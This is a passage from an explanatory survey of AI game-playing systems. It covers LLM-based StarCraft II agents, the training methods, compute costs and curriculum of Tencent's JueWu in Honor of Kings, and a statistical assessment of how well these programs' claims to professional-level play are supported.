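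Later agents added ways to improve the model's decisions. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that controls units through detailed actions and improved with further training. In *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026), a second model predicts in text the result of a proposed action, and the agent revises the action before taking it. This raised win rates by 30, 15 and 30 percent at levels 5, 6 and 7. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) covers four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, mainly at levels 5 and 6. These models were several generations old by August 2026, so the claim in the title may not hold for newer ones.

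*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a slow model and a fast one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sets goals, such as a second base or an attack, and takes about 28 seconds to produce a plan. JEV, a model that picks one option from a list, chooses each command in about 0.4 seconds. The game runs in real time throughout. When JEV played alone against the level 2 bot, it did not build a new base in 20 minutes. A base costs 400 minerals, but JEV never had more than 335 because it kept spending on smaller things. With a plan in place, the software blocks low-priority purchases until the agent can afford the base.

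The combined system won all four games at levels 5 to 7 and lost one at level 8, where the bot sees the whole map. All the games were on one map, as Protoss against Zerg. The two versions also differed in other ways, so the improvement cannot be attributed to planning alone. The combined system also lost 98 of 105 separate small battles, where precise control matters more than strategy.

JEV-Star needed no training for the game, but its two models cost $3.71 per game on average, almost all of it for the planner. A trained network such as DI-star is expensive to train but cheap to run on a home computer. At JEV-Star's price, DI-star's 100 million training games would have cost about $370 million, so an agent like JEV-Star could not practise at anything near the scale of league training.

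Another approach uses the language model only before the game. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, gave coding agents a description of StarCraft II, its raw interface and an empty file. Each agent wrote a program, tested it in the game and revised it until it judged the program good enough. The finished program played 16 games on unfamiliar maps without calling any model. In one session, an agent's program won a test game just before time ran out. The agent found that the army had been wandering because the program had no record of enemy buildings to attack. After the agent added a systematic search of the map, the same test took 67 percent less game time.

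| Player | Bot level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo with text interface, 2023 | 5 | 12 of 20 games |
| StarEvolve, 7-billion-parameter model, 2025 | 7 | 73% |
| JEV-Star, 2026 | 7 | 2 of 2 games |
| Programs written by Claude Fable 5, 2026 | 7 | 59% |
| Programs written by GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 7 | 44 of 48 games |
| Programs written by GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 10 | 33 of 48 games |

The table identifies the levels by number because their names vary between papers. Level 7, for example, is "Elite" in *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) and "VeryHard" in other papers.

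At level 7, the programs from Astra's three sessions averaged more than 14 wins out of 16 within an hour of starting. Huang and Xiao give the cost of sessions only for a much simpler game, about $15 each with Astra. Neither that price nor JEV-Star's includes training the language models.

Judged only on games against the built-in bots, Astra's programs come fairly close to the adapted DI-star agents, which won 81 to 89 percent of games at level 10. But a program's author can tune it to beat a bot that always plays in a similar way. Astra's level 7 programs won at most one of six games at level 10, while its best level 10 program won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels. Neither Huang and Xiao nor Ma, Zhao and colleagues tested their systems against people, who can study an opponent's habits and change strategy between games.

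## JueWu: team play in Honor of Kings with forty heroes

The StarCraft II programs all played fewer races than the version of AlphaStar described in *Nature*, but Tencent's researchers trained a team to play Honor of Kings with 40 heroes, compared with OpenAI Five's 17 in Dota 2. Honor of Kings is a simpler game, however. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, it has a smaller map than Dota 2, fewer abilities per hero, fewer items that players have to activate, and usually shorter games.

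Tencent calls the project JueWu, a Chinese name meaning "insight and intelligence". Before the 40-hero team, its researchers built a team that learned only by imitating human players, and an agent for one-on-one games. Both used a separate network for each hero, which avoided the main difficulty of a large hero pool.

### Imitation, one hero at a time

JueWu-SL, which learned only by imitation, was playing strong human teams by November 2018, two years before the paper about it, *Supervised Learning Achieves Human-Level Performance in MOBA Games*, appeared. It therefore can't count as a reproduction of OpenAI Five's victory over OG in April 2019.

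Each hero's network learned from 100 million examples, taken from about 120,000 games played by the top 1 percent of players. The engineers kept only games in which the player scored better than 90 percent of people using the same hero. Training each network took about 36 hours on 16 Nvidia P40 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours.

A player's movement at one instant reveals little about where the hero is going, so the engineers added the hero's destination to the training examples. They divided the map into 576 regions and labelled each moment with the region where the player next made a series of attacks. A second label gave the player's position halfway between two attacks, on a finer grid around the hero. The network learned to predict both labels and used its predictions when choosing an action. A version without these predictions won 31 percent of its games against the full program.

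Choosing the right training examples mattered even more. Heroes with a lot of health survive longer under attack, so recordings contain more examples of people hitting them. A network trained on the raw data therefore tends to attack these heroes, even though fragile heroes that deal heavy damage are usually better targets. The engineers corrected this by taking the same number of examples from every complete attack. They also sorted play into six kinds of scene, such as fighting heroes, attacking turrets and collecting gold, and balanced the number of examples from each. A version trained without the sorting by scene won 17 percent of its games against the full version.

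One human team exploited a gap in what the program had learned by invading its "jungle", the area where neutral monsters live, at the start of the game and gaining an early lead. The engineers selected recordings of team fights in that area and trained the network further on them, after which it could handle the invasion. This fix took few resources, but it needed people to find the weakness and suitable human games to learn from. Tencent, which publishes Honor of Kings, has a vast supply of recordings that an outside laboratory couldn't get by buying more GPUs.

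Training a network for each of the 101 heroes in the game in October 2020 would take about 58,000 GPU-hours, at 576 GPU-hours per network. The paper argues that imitation is faster than reinforcement learning and easier to extend to new heroes, but accepts that reinforcement learning can reach a higher level given enough time and hardware.

### One hero against one

Players mostly use the one-against-one mode to practise, so there are few good recordings to imitate. The agent in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* learned by self-play instead.

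Training used 48 P40 GPUs and 18,000 CPU cores per hero. In the published example, a marksman called DiRenjie beat the built-in bot in every game after about 6 hours of training, reached the level of the top 1 percent of players after 30, and was comparable to professionals after 70. Progress levelled off after about 80 hours, or 3,840 GPU-hours and 1.4 million CPU core-hours. The agent gained about 500 years of experience a day, or almost 1,700 years in 80 hours, more than an AlphaStar agent gained in 44 days.

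Tencent's engineers added three components to a basic version of the DiRenjie agent, separately and then together. An action mask rules out actions that are impossible or pointless, such as walking into an obstacle or using an ability that is still recharging. Target attention compares the current situation with a description of each unit to decide which one to attack. The LSTM, a memory layer, helps the agent learn effective sequences of abilities.

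| Version | Win rate against the basic version | Hours until progress levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | – | 80 |
| With action mask | 50.5% | 65 |
| With target attention | 75% | 90 |
| With LSTM | 73% | 100 |
| With all three | 90% | 80 |

Of the three additions, only the action mask shortened training by itself. It cut training time by 19 percent without changing the agent's strength. The engineers based it on what experienced players know, so the agent didn't have to learn by trial and error that certain actions were useless. Target attention and the LSTM made the agent stronger but lengthened training. With all three, the agent became much stronger than the basic version in the same 80 hours of training.

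In another test, training games started from random moments instead of the beginning. The agent's performance levelled off 15 percent sooner, which would look like an improvement by training time alone, but it won only 40 percent of its games against an agent trained from the start of each game.

### A limit on old mistakes

OpenAI trained on the most recent games it could. Tencent instead changed PPO so that older games would disrupt training less.

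When the advantage A is negative, Tencent's dual-clip PPO replaces the usual quantity with

max( min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ), c·A ),

where r is again the action's new probability divided by its old one, ε is 0.2 and c is 3.

Suppose an agent attacked when its policy gave attacking a 1 percent probability, and the attack went badly, so A is −1. By the time the learner processes this example, the policy gives attacking a 10 percent probability in the same situation, so r is 10. The clipped ratio is 1.2, and ordinary PPO takes the smaller of −10 and −1.2, which is −10. Dual-clip PPO then takes the larger of −10 and −3, so the term is −3.

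Limiting the term to −3 removes the old example's influence on the update entirely, because training changes the policy according to how each term varies with r, and −3 is a constant. Under ordinary PPO, the example would have about ten times as much influence as one with a ratio of 1. The agent loses little by ignoring the old example, because if the current policy does attack too often, new games will soon supply examples of the mistake.

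In the 40-hero experiments, dual-clip PPO gave a higher Elo rating than ordinary PPO for the same training time and hardware. The earlier one-against-one paper doesn't report a separate test of the method.

### Why more heroes are hard

A program that controls five heroes has to cope with different teammates and opponents in every game. The number of line-ups is the number of ways to choose ten heroes multiplied by the number of ways to divide them into two teams:

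17 heroes: C(17,10) × C(10,5) = 4,900,896

40 heroes: C(40,10) × C(10,5) = 213,610,453,056

A pool of 40 heroes has about 43,600 times as many possible line-ups as a pool of 17. Even 30 million matches would cover at most 0.014 percent of the larger pool's line-ups, so the program has to apply what it learns from one line-up to others. Each hero also gets less practice, because with random selection a hero appears in only 25 percent of games with the larger pool, compared with 59 percent with the smaller one.

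In its post on the OG match, OpenAI (2019) reported that training slowed very little when it expanded the hero pool from 5 to 18. It then trained with up to 25 heroes for several weeks. The program played the new heroes at about the level of the top 5 percent of Dota players and was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tencent's paper on playing with 40 heroes, describes the result as "unacceptably slow training and degraded AI performance" and cites it as evidence that random line-ups can make learning collapse.

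OpenAI's own account is milder. OpenAI suggests that the network may have been too small, the method of matching opponents may have needed work, or the new heroes may simply have needed more time to catch up. These heroes were added after the program had mastered the others, so they had to learn against expert opponents.

An experiment by Berner and colleagues avoided that problem by including every hero from the beginning. Early training with 80 heroes was about 80 percent as fast as with 17. Each hero appeared in only one game in eight, so most of the early skills must have carried over between heroes. But all the test games used the same five heroes, so the experiment didn't measure how well the program played the other 75. It also covered only early training. Berner and colleagues expected a full run with 80 heroes to take about 20 percent longer than Rerun, but acknowledged that the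 slowdown could grow later.

### From fixed teams to random ones

Tencent used a curriculum in which the program learned to control heroes in a few fixed teams before it had to combine them freely. The engineers divided the 40 heroes into four groups of ten. Within each group, the same five heroes always played against the same other five. The engineers used records of human games to choose teams that each won about half the time, because balanced games had worked better for self-play.

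A separate network, called a teacher, learned each of the four matches by reinforcement learning. Each teacher had 9 million parameters and trained for about 72 hours on half the hardware, so the engineers could train two at once and finish all four in 144 hours. None of the teachers faced an unfamiliar line-up.

The engineers then trained one student network of 17 million parameters to reproduce all four teachers, a process called policy distillation. For each teacher, the training minimised

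H(π_teacher, π_student) + Σₖ (Vₖ,teacher − Vₖ,student)²,

averaged over the game situations. Here π is a set of action probabilities and the Vₖ are estimates of future reward. H is the cross-entropy, the same measure as in ROA-Star's scouting reward, with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct answers.

If the teacher attacks with probability 70 percent and retreats with probability 30 percent, a student that gives each action 50 percent has a cross-entropy of 0.69. The cross-entropy falls to its minimum of 0.61 when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Each situation gives the student a target probability for every action, which is far more information than the result of a whole game.

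The student chose the actions in these practice games, and the teachers supplied the targets. A student's mistakes lead to situations a good teacher would rarely reach, so the teachers' games alone would give it few examples of how to recover. After 48 hours, the student's rating was only slightly below the teachers', and a single network could play all 40 heroes, though only in the teams it had practised.

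For the last 144 hours, the program returned to reinforcement learning with random line-ups from the whole hero pool. By then, every hero had a similar amount of training. In OpenAI's 25-hero attempt, heroes with little training trained alongside heroes with much more. The curriculum avoids this imbalance and also reduces the number of line-ups at the start.

### Five estimates instead of one

Like OpenAI Five, Tencent's agents received many smaller rewards besides the one for winning. Tencent divided the rewards into five categories and trained the value network to predict each one separately:

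- farming: gold, experience, mana (the energy that powers abilities) and attacks on monsters
- kills, deaths, assists and related events
- health and damage to enemy heroes
- attacks on turrets and the enemy base
- destruction of the enemy base, which wins the game.

The total estimate is a weighted sum, V = Σ wₖVₖ, and training reduces the squared error of each part. A single estimate might work poorly, judging by the published reward weights. The agent earns 0.005 per unit of gold and 2.5 for winning, so 500 gold is worth as much as a victory, and a hero can collect about that much in a minute. A single combined error could therefore come mostly from predicting gold, while separate errors still train the network to predict the rare events. The weights wₖ also affect the balance, but the paper doesn't give them.

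As in AlphaStar, the value network received information during training that was hidden from the policy. This information consisted of 560 numbers describing such things as the positions of enemy heroes and monsters. In tests with equal training time and hardware, both the hidden information and the five-part estimate improved the agent's rating compared with using the kind of value estimate in OpenAI Five.

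Tencent's team depended on human knowledge, although it did not imitate recorded games. Game experts helped group the rewards, and the engineers chose the weights by hand. Some choices changed between projects. An agent in the 40-hero project gained a full point for killing an enemy hero, whereas the one-against-one agent lost half a point, perhaps because a kill already brought gold and experience.

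### Choosing heroes by tree search

A table of line-ups like OpenAI Five's would need 214 billion entries for 40 heroes, so Tencent used Monte Carlo tree search, which examines only the more promising sequences of picks.

Each position in the tree is a partly completed draft. The search repeatedly follows a sequence of picks, adds a new position at the end, estimates its value and uses that estimate to update the earlier positions. In the standard version that Tencent used, the search follows the hero with the highest

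Q + C√(ln N / n),

where Q is the average estimated result after picking that hero, n is how often the search has tried the hero, N is how often it has visited the position, and C sets how much it explores. A hero that the search has rarely tried gets a larger bonus, so one poor early estimate doesn't eliminate it.

The estimates came from two small networks. After training, the 40-hero team played 30 million matches against itself, and the engineers used the results to train the first network to predict the winner from the ten heroes alone. They then generated 10 million complete drafts with tree search and labelled each with the first network's prediction. They used these drafts to train the second network to evaluate unfinished ones.

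Teams drafted by tree search won 86 percent of 1,000 matches against randomly drafted teams, and 68 percent of another 1,000 against teams drafted by always taking the available hero with the highest win rate. A program with a large hero pool can therefore gain a real advantage before the game starts, even if it controls its heroes no better than the other side.

### The cost, and the missing GPU model

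The 40-hero run used 320 GPUs and 35,000 CPUs for 336 hours.

| Stage | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Four teachers | 144 | 46,080 |
| Distillation | 48 | 15,360 |
| Random line-ups | 144 | 46,080 |
| Total | 336 | 107,520 |

This is slightly below DI-star's estimated 117,000 GPU-hours and a little over half of TStarBot-X's 197,000. The run also used about 11.8 million CPU-hours. Rerun used 1,024 GPUs for about two months, which is more than ten times the GPU-hours of Tencent's run, although the two companies' GPUs may have differed in speed.

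The drafting system added to this total. Games between JueWu-SL and other programs lasted about 12 to 16 minutes. If the 30 million drafting matches averaged 15 minutes, they amount to about 860 years of play. With one game per CPU at normal speed, they would have taken almost nine days. At about ten times normal speed, the rate implied by the one-against-one system's figures, they would have taken less than a day. Tencent doesn't report the actual time.

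A FLOP total is harder to establish because the paper doesn't name the GPU. The run lasted 3.87 × 10^8 GPU-seconds, so

FLOP = 3.87 × 10^8 × peak speed × utilization.

Nvidia's rated speeds give the following totals at the 33 percent utilization assumed for AlphaStar:

| Assumed GPU and type of arithmetic | Peak speed | FLOP | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| P40, 32-bit | 12 teraflop/s | 1.5 × 10^21 | 18 |
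| V100, 32-bit | 15.7 teraflop/s | 2.0 × 10^21 | 23 |
| V100, mixed 16- and 32-bit | 125 teraflop/s | 1.6 × 10^22 | 185 |

The type of arithmetic matters much more than the choice between these two cards. Tencent's earlier papers support the lower estimates, because JueWu-SL and the one-against-one agent both trained on P40s, and the one-against-one agent used 32-bit arithmetic for training. But that agent's cluster had 1,064 GPUs, a mixture of P40s and V100s. The later cluster must have had about 2,000, since it could run six or seven 320-GPU experiments at once, and the later paper does not identify the additional cards.

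Depending on the row, Tencent's run used between about an eighth of Rerun's 150 petaflop/s-days and slightly more than the full amount. The comparison is also uneven because Rerun's total counts only updates to the network, while Tencent's GPUs also chose actions in the training games. Tencent's run clearly used fewer GPU-hours, but any estimate of how much it reduced FLOP has a wide margin of error.

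As with the StarCraft II programs, the published compute figure leaves out development. Tencent says its tests of individual components used the same time and hardware as the final version. If so, each alternative version used another 107,520 GPU-hours.

### The saving grew with the hero pool

Using the same amount of hardware for both, Tencent compared its curriculum with a baseline that trained on random line-ups from the start, as OpenAI Five had. The target was the rating of an agent trained on only ten heroes, which quickly reached professional level.

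| | 20 heroes | 40 heroes |
|---|---|---|
| Possible line-ups | 46.6 million | 214 billion |
| Curriculum: teachers | 72 hours | 144 hours |
| Curriculum: distillation | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Curriculum: random line-ups | 24 hours | 144 hours |
| Curriculum: total | 144 hours | 336 hours |
| Baseline | 192 hours | Still 400 Elo short after 480 hours |

The curriculum saved a quarter of the training time with 20 heroes and at least 30 percent with 40. The true saving with 40 must be higher, because the baseline was still far below the target when Tencent stopped it. A player rated 400 Elo below an opponent wins only about one game in eleven. The baseline had by then used 153,600 GPU-hours, 43 percent more than the successful run. Nobody knows how much longer it would have needed, or whether it would ever have reached the target.

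The measured saving in computation therefore grew with the difficulty of the task. An experiment on the smaller pool alone would have made the curriculum seem only modestly useful, but with 40 heroes it may have determined whether training succeeded at all. No single figure can express how much computation the curriculum saves.

Doubling the number of heroes doubled the number of teachers the curriculum needed, but distillation took the same time and the final stage took six times as long. The longer final stage suggests that learning to combine heroes remained hard even when the program could already control them. For all 101 heroes, training ten or eleven teachers would take about 15 to 17 days on the same hardware, but two measurements are too few to predict the length of the final stage.

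The baseline may have failed partly because its network was too small. Tencent's final network had 17 million parameters, compared with about 159 million for OpenAI Five, and OpenAI suspected that even its own network might have been too small for 25 heroes. A larger network might have learned 40 heroes from random line-ups, in which case the curriculum partly made up for limited capacity. But a larger network would have needed more computation per step, so the curriculum could still have required less computation overall. Tencent also appears to have trained each version only once, so it is unclear how much the training times would vary between runs.

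The 20-hero result is the more relevant comparison with OpenAI Five, which had a pool of 17 heroes. With 20 heroes, the curriculum reduced training time by a factor of only 1.33, so it can't be the main reason Tencent needed less than a tenth of Rerun's GPU-hours. Most of that difference must come from the simpler game, the smaller network, the hardware and Tencent's other changes to training.

### After the forty-hero team

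In October 2020, Tencent was training a version with all 101 heroes. It is unclear whether the company finished it or published a successor in 2025 or 2026. The 2025 review of game-playing systems still uses the 2020 team as its example for Honor of Kings. Tencent also used the technology in the game itself, where ordinary players faced weaker versions, and it used a related tool to test whether new or altered heroes were too strong.

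Outside researchers gained access to a smaller part of the game. *Honor of Kings Arena* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provided a Python interface with twenty heroes and results from methods that need only moderate hardware. It mainly studied generalization, or whether an agent's skill carries over to situations it did not train on. *Hokoff* (2024) added recorded games and tests for offline reinforcement learning. Each observation in its one-against-one tasks contains 725 numbers, compared with 9,227 in training the 40-hero team. These releases make learning methods easier to compare, but they don't let outsiders repeat Tencent's largest experiment.

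The clearest example of a cheaper Dota 2 agent at professional level is still OpenAI's own Rerun. It is uncertain whether any other group has trained a Dota 2 agent to that level for less. When OpenAI retired OpenAI Five from competition in 2019, it said it would keep using the game for research, including work on learning from less data.

General-purpose AI models still do poorly at even basic MOBA play when they have to use the screen as people do. *LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tested three models on 36 tasks in League of Legends, another MOBA, without pausing the game while they chose their actions. The tasks included buying a particular item within seven minutes and killing a beginner-level bot. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 25 percent, and none of the three killed an enemy hero in any task that required it. Two experienced players completed all 36 tasks between them.

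Delay was part of the problem. Astra took about 7.5 seconds per response at its lowest reasoning setting, nearly 40 times as long as Tencent's 40-hero system. At its highest setting, it took almost 17 seconds and completed 17 percent of the tasks. But speed alone wouldn't have been enough, since DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash responded in 2.8 seconds and completed only 6 percent.

Following a match on screen is also hard. *MOBA-VL* (Zhong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to commentate on professional games, including Honor of Kings and Dota 2, and rewarded it for describing important events. The model still mentioned only 42 percent of these events. Tencent's agents never had to learn to read the screen, because the game engine gave them the position, health and status of every visible unit.

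## Whether the later systems reached the same level of play

Developers have called most of these programs professional-level, expert or superhuman, on evidence that ranges from a handful of games to more than 600,000. The labels cover at least four different claims:

- The program beats experts: it wins most of its games against very good players, such as those in StarCraft II's Master and Grandmaster leagues.
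- It matches professionals: it wins about half its games against them.
- It beats professionals reliably: it wins a large majority of a long series against several of them.
- It withstands study: people who can play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses never find a way to win regularly.

"Professional-level" usually means that a program plays as well as professionals. "Superhuman" is used more loosely. Berner and colleagues apply it to OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions but lost 42 games to the public. None of these programs has been shown to be superhuman in the strict sense of continuing to beat people who have studied how it plays.

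| Program | Beats experts | Matches professionals | Beats professionals reliably | Withstands study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, January 2019 | Yes | Yes | Likely | Untested |
| AlphaStar, October 2019 | Yes | Likely | Not shown | Untested |
| OpenAI Five | Yes | Yes | Likely | No |
| StarCraft Commander (SCC) | Yes | Likely | Not shown | Untested |
| TStarBot-X | Yes | Untested | Untested | Untested |
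| DI-star | Claimed | Claimed | Not shown | Untested |
| ROA-Star | Yes | Likely | Not shown | Untested |
| JueWu, 40 heroes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

Each answer applies only to the version of the game that the program played, which was often much narrower than the full game.

### What a few games can show

An exact 95 percent interval gives the range of true win rates that fit a result reasonably well. Its lower end is the win rate at which a program would do this well or better only 2.5 percent of the time. If a program wins all n of its games, the lower end L satisfies Lⁿ = 0.025, so

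L = 0.025^(1/n).

SCC won all four of its games against professionals, which gives an L of 0.40, so it might still lose more often than it won in a longer series. A program exactly as good as its opponents would win four games in a row one time in 16. L rises above 0.50 only after six straight wins, and above 0.90 only after 36.

| Program | Opponents | Games won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
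| AlphaStar, January 2019 | TLO, not playing his usual race | 5 of 5 | 48–100% |
| AlphaStar, January 2019 | MaNa | 5 of 5 | 48–100% |
| AlphaStar, camera prototype | MaNa | 0 of 1 | 0–98% |
| OpenAI Five | OG, world champions | 2 of 2 | 16–100% |
| OpenAI Five | All professionals, by Tencent's count | 8 of 8 | 63–100% |
| SCC, earlier versions | Two Grandmasters | 8 of 10 | 44–97% |
| SCC, final version | TIME and TooDming | 4 of 4 | 40–100% |
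| TStarBot-X | Two Masters, not playing their usual races | 24 of 24 | 86–100% |
| TStarBot-X | Two Grandmasters | 11 of 12 | 62–100% |
| ROA-Star | herO | 3 of 5 | 15–95% |
| JueWu, 20 heroes | Professional teams | 30 of 30 | 88–100% |
| JueWu, 40 heroes | Professional teams | 40 of 42 | 84–99% |

These intervals assume that every game is independent and that the program's chance of winning never changes. But people learn from their losses, some opponents are stronger than others, and developers often test several versions of a program. The uncertainty is therefore greater than the table shows, especially where one or two people played all the games.

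### AlphaStar's record

Tencent's paper *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits "AlphaStar Final" with ten wins and one loss against professionals, but that record combines the results of two earlier versions. According to Vinyals and colleagues, a preliminary version won the ten games in December 2018, and an early camera prototype lost the other. They use the name "AlphaStar Final" for the later program that played on the public ladder.

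The ten wins are also weaker evidence than they look. TLO, a professional Zerg player, had to play Protoss, which DeepMind says he played at Grandmaster level. Only MaNa's five losses came from a professional playing his own race. DeepMind also drew a different agent from its league for each game, so a weakness that a professional noticed in one game might not exist in the next opponent.

AlphaStar Final played 90 ladder games on anonymous accounts, 30 with each race. Blizzard's matchmaking system chose the opponents and maps. AlphaStar was rated 6,275 MMR with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, which put it above 99.8 percent of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

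To check their rating calculation, Vinyals and colleagues also applied it to TLO's 200 most recent games and got 6,334. This makes it possible to estimate how AlphaStar Final would have done against him. In Blizzard's model, a player rated r beats one rated s with a probability of about

Φ((r − s) / 568),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On that basis, AlphaStar would have beaten TLO in 46 percent of games as Protoss, 31 percent as Terran and 19 percent as Zerg. Each of AlphaStar's ratings rests on only 30 games, however, which leaves an uncertainty of at least 250 points in either direction.

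Playing its best race, the published AlphaStar was therefore roughly as strong as a professional, and there is no good evidence that it was stronger. TLO said in DeepMind's October announcement that it "doesn't feel superhuman", and MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. A later program doesn't need to beat professionals 10–1 to match its level of play, but it is hard to match the range of conditions in which AlphaStar reached that level.

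### The later StarCraft II programs

Wang and colleagues tested SCC against four ladder players on the Korean server while it was still training. Each played five games.

| Opponent's league | Opponent's MMR | SCC's training | Score for SCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 3,800 | 23 days | 5–0 |
| Master | 5,000 | 30 days | 4–1 |
| Grandmaster | 5,500 | 39 days | 3–2 |
| Grandmaster | 5,200 | 47 days | 5–0 |

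The combined record of 17 wins in 20 games is misleading because SCC improved between sets and the opponents differed greatly in skill. The closest set was against the highest-rated player. In some games, Wang and colleagues asked people to try "cheese" strategies, which are risky surprise attacks that can catch an unprepared opponent. They report that SCC handled these attacks well.

The final agents had an average Elo above 1,500, compared with 1,240 for the version that won the last set. If those ratings carry over to games against people, the final agents were considerably stronger than any version the ladder players had faced. On 21 June 2020, they beat two professional tournament champions, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each. Every game was Terran against Terran. Wang and colleagues don't say whether Terran was each player's usual race, and if it wasn't, the wins are weaker evidence of the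 agents' strength.

Against TIME, SCC built large numbers of Vikings, aircraft that can land and fight on the ground, and kept them landed. Human players rarely do this, though some took it up afterwards. An unfamiliar strategy is most effective the first time an opponent meets it, and a best-of-three match gives a losing player only one game to learn from. But both professionals praised SCC's economy and constant harassment, and thought its control of individual units could still improve, so the wins evidently didn't depend only on fast and precise clicking.

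TStarBot-X played more games, but none against known professionals. Han and colleagues invited two Masters, who lost all 24 of their games, and two Grandmasters, who won one of 12. The Masters normally played Protoss or Terran but had to play Zerg, so their results are weak evidence of how the program would do against Zerg specialists. Both Grandmasters regularly played Zerg. One, who was in the top 50 on the Korean or Chinese ladder, won one of his five games. The other lost three games to the 55-day version and four to the 57-day version.

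Each player had to play at least three games in a row and could then continue, so the totals depend partly on how long each player wanted to keep playing. The Grandmaster who won said TStarBot-X was bad at multitasking and at dealing with an opponent who does several things at once. Five games were too few to show whether he could have used this possible weakness to win regularly.

The SCC paper gave a less favourable account, in which TStarBot-X performed about as well as two Master players whose main race wasn't Zerg. That account described an earlier agent, which Han, Xiong and Sun (2020) had tested only against Diamond and Master players in the first version of their paper, from November 2020. The agent that played Grandmasters came from the longer training run reported in 2021.

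The evidence for DI-star is much weaker. SenseTime announced in June 2022 that DI-star had reached parity with top professionals "in multiple games", but named no opponents and gave no scores. The announcement quotes Zhou Hang, a former Chinese champion who said DI-star was comparable to professionals, but he worked for SenseTime. SourcePulse's *DI-star by opendilab*, a third-party summary of the project, lists the professional Harstem among DI-star's opponents, also without a score. Because DI-star is public, outsiders could test the claim.

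ROA-Star faced a stronger named opponent than SCC did. It won three of five games against herO, then the second-ranked Protoss professional, so it could probably compete with professionals when both sides played Protoss. This result doesn't show that it was the better player, because a program with a 40 percent chance of winning each game would still win at least three of five about a third of the time.

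### Professional teams and the public

OpenAI Five's two wins over OG are impressive because of the opponent, but two games can't establish a win rate. Tencent's count of eight wins in eight professional games is better evidence, though it leaves out games that earlier versions lost. OpenAI's *The International 2018 results* attributes losses at that year's Dota 2 world championship to insufficient training, bugs and the remaining scripted logic. Those versions came from the same long training run, so the record against professionals depends on which stage of the run counts as OpenAI Five.

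OpenAI then opened OpenAI Five to the public from 18 to 21 April 2019. It played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of them (99.4 percent). The human team abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, sometimes just after an unfavourable draft. Berner and colleagues counted these as wins because people often leave games they expect to lose. Excluding them lowers the win rate only slightly, to 99.0 percent (4,075 of 4,117).

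Only 29 teams accounted for OpenAI Five's 42 losses. The first to win was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that one team won ten games and three others won three in a row. GamesBeat gives a win rate of 24 percent for the teams that won at least once.

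An average team could not have won ten games by luck. People won one game in 173 overall, so an average team would have needed more than 1,700 games to expect ten wins. Even without sleep, a team could play only about 130 games of 45 minutes in four days. This team was either far better than most or had found a method that worked repeatedly. Either way, players who studied OpenAI Five could beat it repeatedly, even though it beat nearly everyone else.

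An earlier OpenAI program for one-against-one Dota shows that a strong player can have simple weaknesses. The professional Sumail called it "unbeatable", but OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* reports that people at a tournament found several ways to beat it over more than 1,000 games. One way was to repeatedly lure the bot's creeps away as soon as they appeared, until dozens were following the player around the map. The bot eventually lost its tower because it had no effective response. A professional playing a normal match would have little reason to try this.

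JueWu has the best record against professionals. Tencent arranged weekly games for ten weeks, from 13 February to 30 April 2020, and encouraged the teams to use their best heroes and try different strategies. The 40-hero program won 40 of 42 games, and an earlier 20-hero version won all 30 of its games. The lower ends of the confidence intervals for these win rates, 84 and 88 percent, are high enough to say that JueWu reliably beat these teams. Tencent doesn't name the teams, so it is hard to judge how close they were to the best in the world, a level OG had reached in Dota 2.

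Tencent then ran a public test from 1 to 5 May, open only to players at about the level of High King, the game's top rank. Anyone who beat JueWu received an honorary title and in-game rewards. JueWu won 627,280 of 642,047 games, or 97.7 percent. Tencent's confidence interval is 97.66 to 97.74 percent, but it treats every game as independent. People could play repeatedly, so thousands of games may have come from the same players, and the true uncertainty is larger.

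JueWu lost 14,767 public games, about one in 43, while OpenAI Five lost one in 173. JueWu's higher loss rate doesn't show that it was the weaker program, because Tencent admitted only top players and OpenAI let anyone play. Tencent doesn't report how the losses were distributed among players. If a few players accounted for many of them, they had probably found a weakness, but if thousands of players won once each, most of the losses could have been ordinary bad games.

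### How the conditions differed

| Program | Part of the game | What it sees | Processing delay | Average actions per minute | Opponents' chance to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, January 2019 | Protoss only, 1 map | All visible units | 350 ms, including waiting | 277 | 5 games, with a new agent each time |
| AlphaStar, October 2019 | All 3 races, 4 maps | Camera view | 110 ms | 200–259, depending on race | Little, since it was anonymous |
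| SCC | Terran only, 1 map | All visible units | 100 ms | About 400 | 2 games for each professional |
| TStarBot-X | Zerg only, 1 map | All visible units | 134–179 ms | 232 | 3 to 13 games |
| OpenAI Five | 17 of 117 heroes | Everything its team can see | Acts every 133 ms | At most 450 for each hero | 4 days of public games |
| JueWu | 40 of 101 heroes | Everything its team can see | 193 ms | 80.5 | 10 weeks with professionals, 5 days with the public |

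The camera is the biggest difference between the October AlphaStar and the later StarCraft II programs in the table. In DeepMind's tests, imitation-trained agents without a camera won 96 percent of their games against the strongest non-cheating built-in bot, and agents with a camera won 87 percent. The camera may be a larger handicap against people, who can attack in two places at once to divide an opponent's attention. TLO noticed that AlphaStar with a camera sometimes missed things when he did this.

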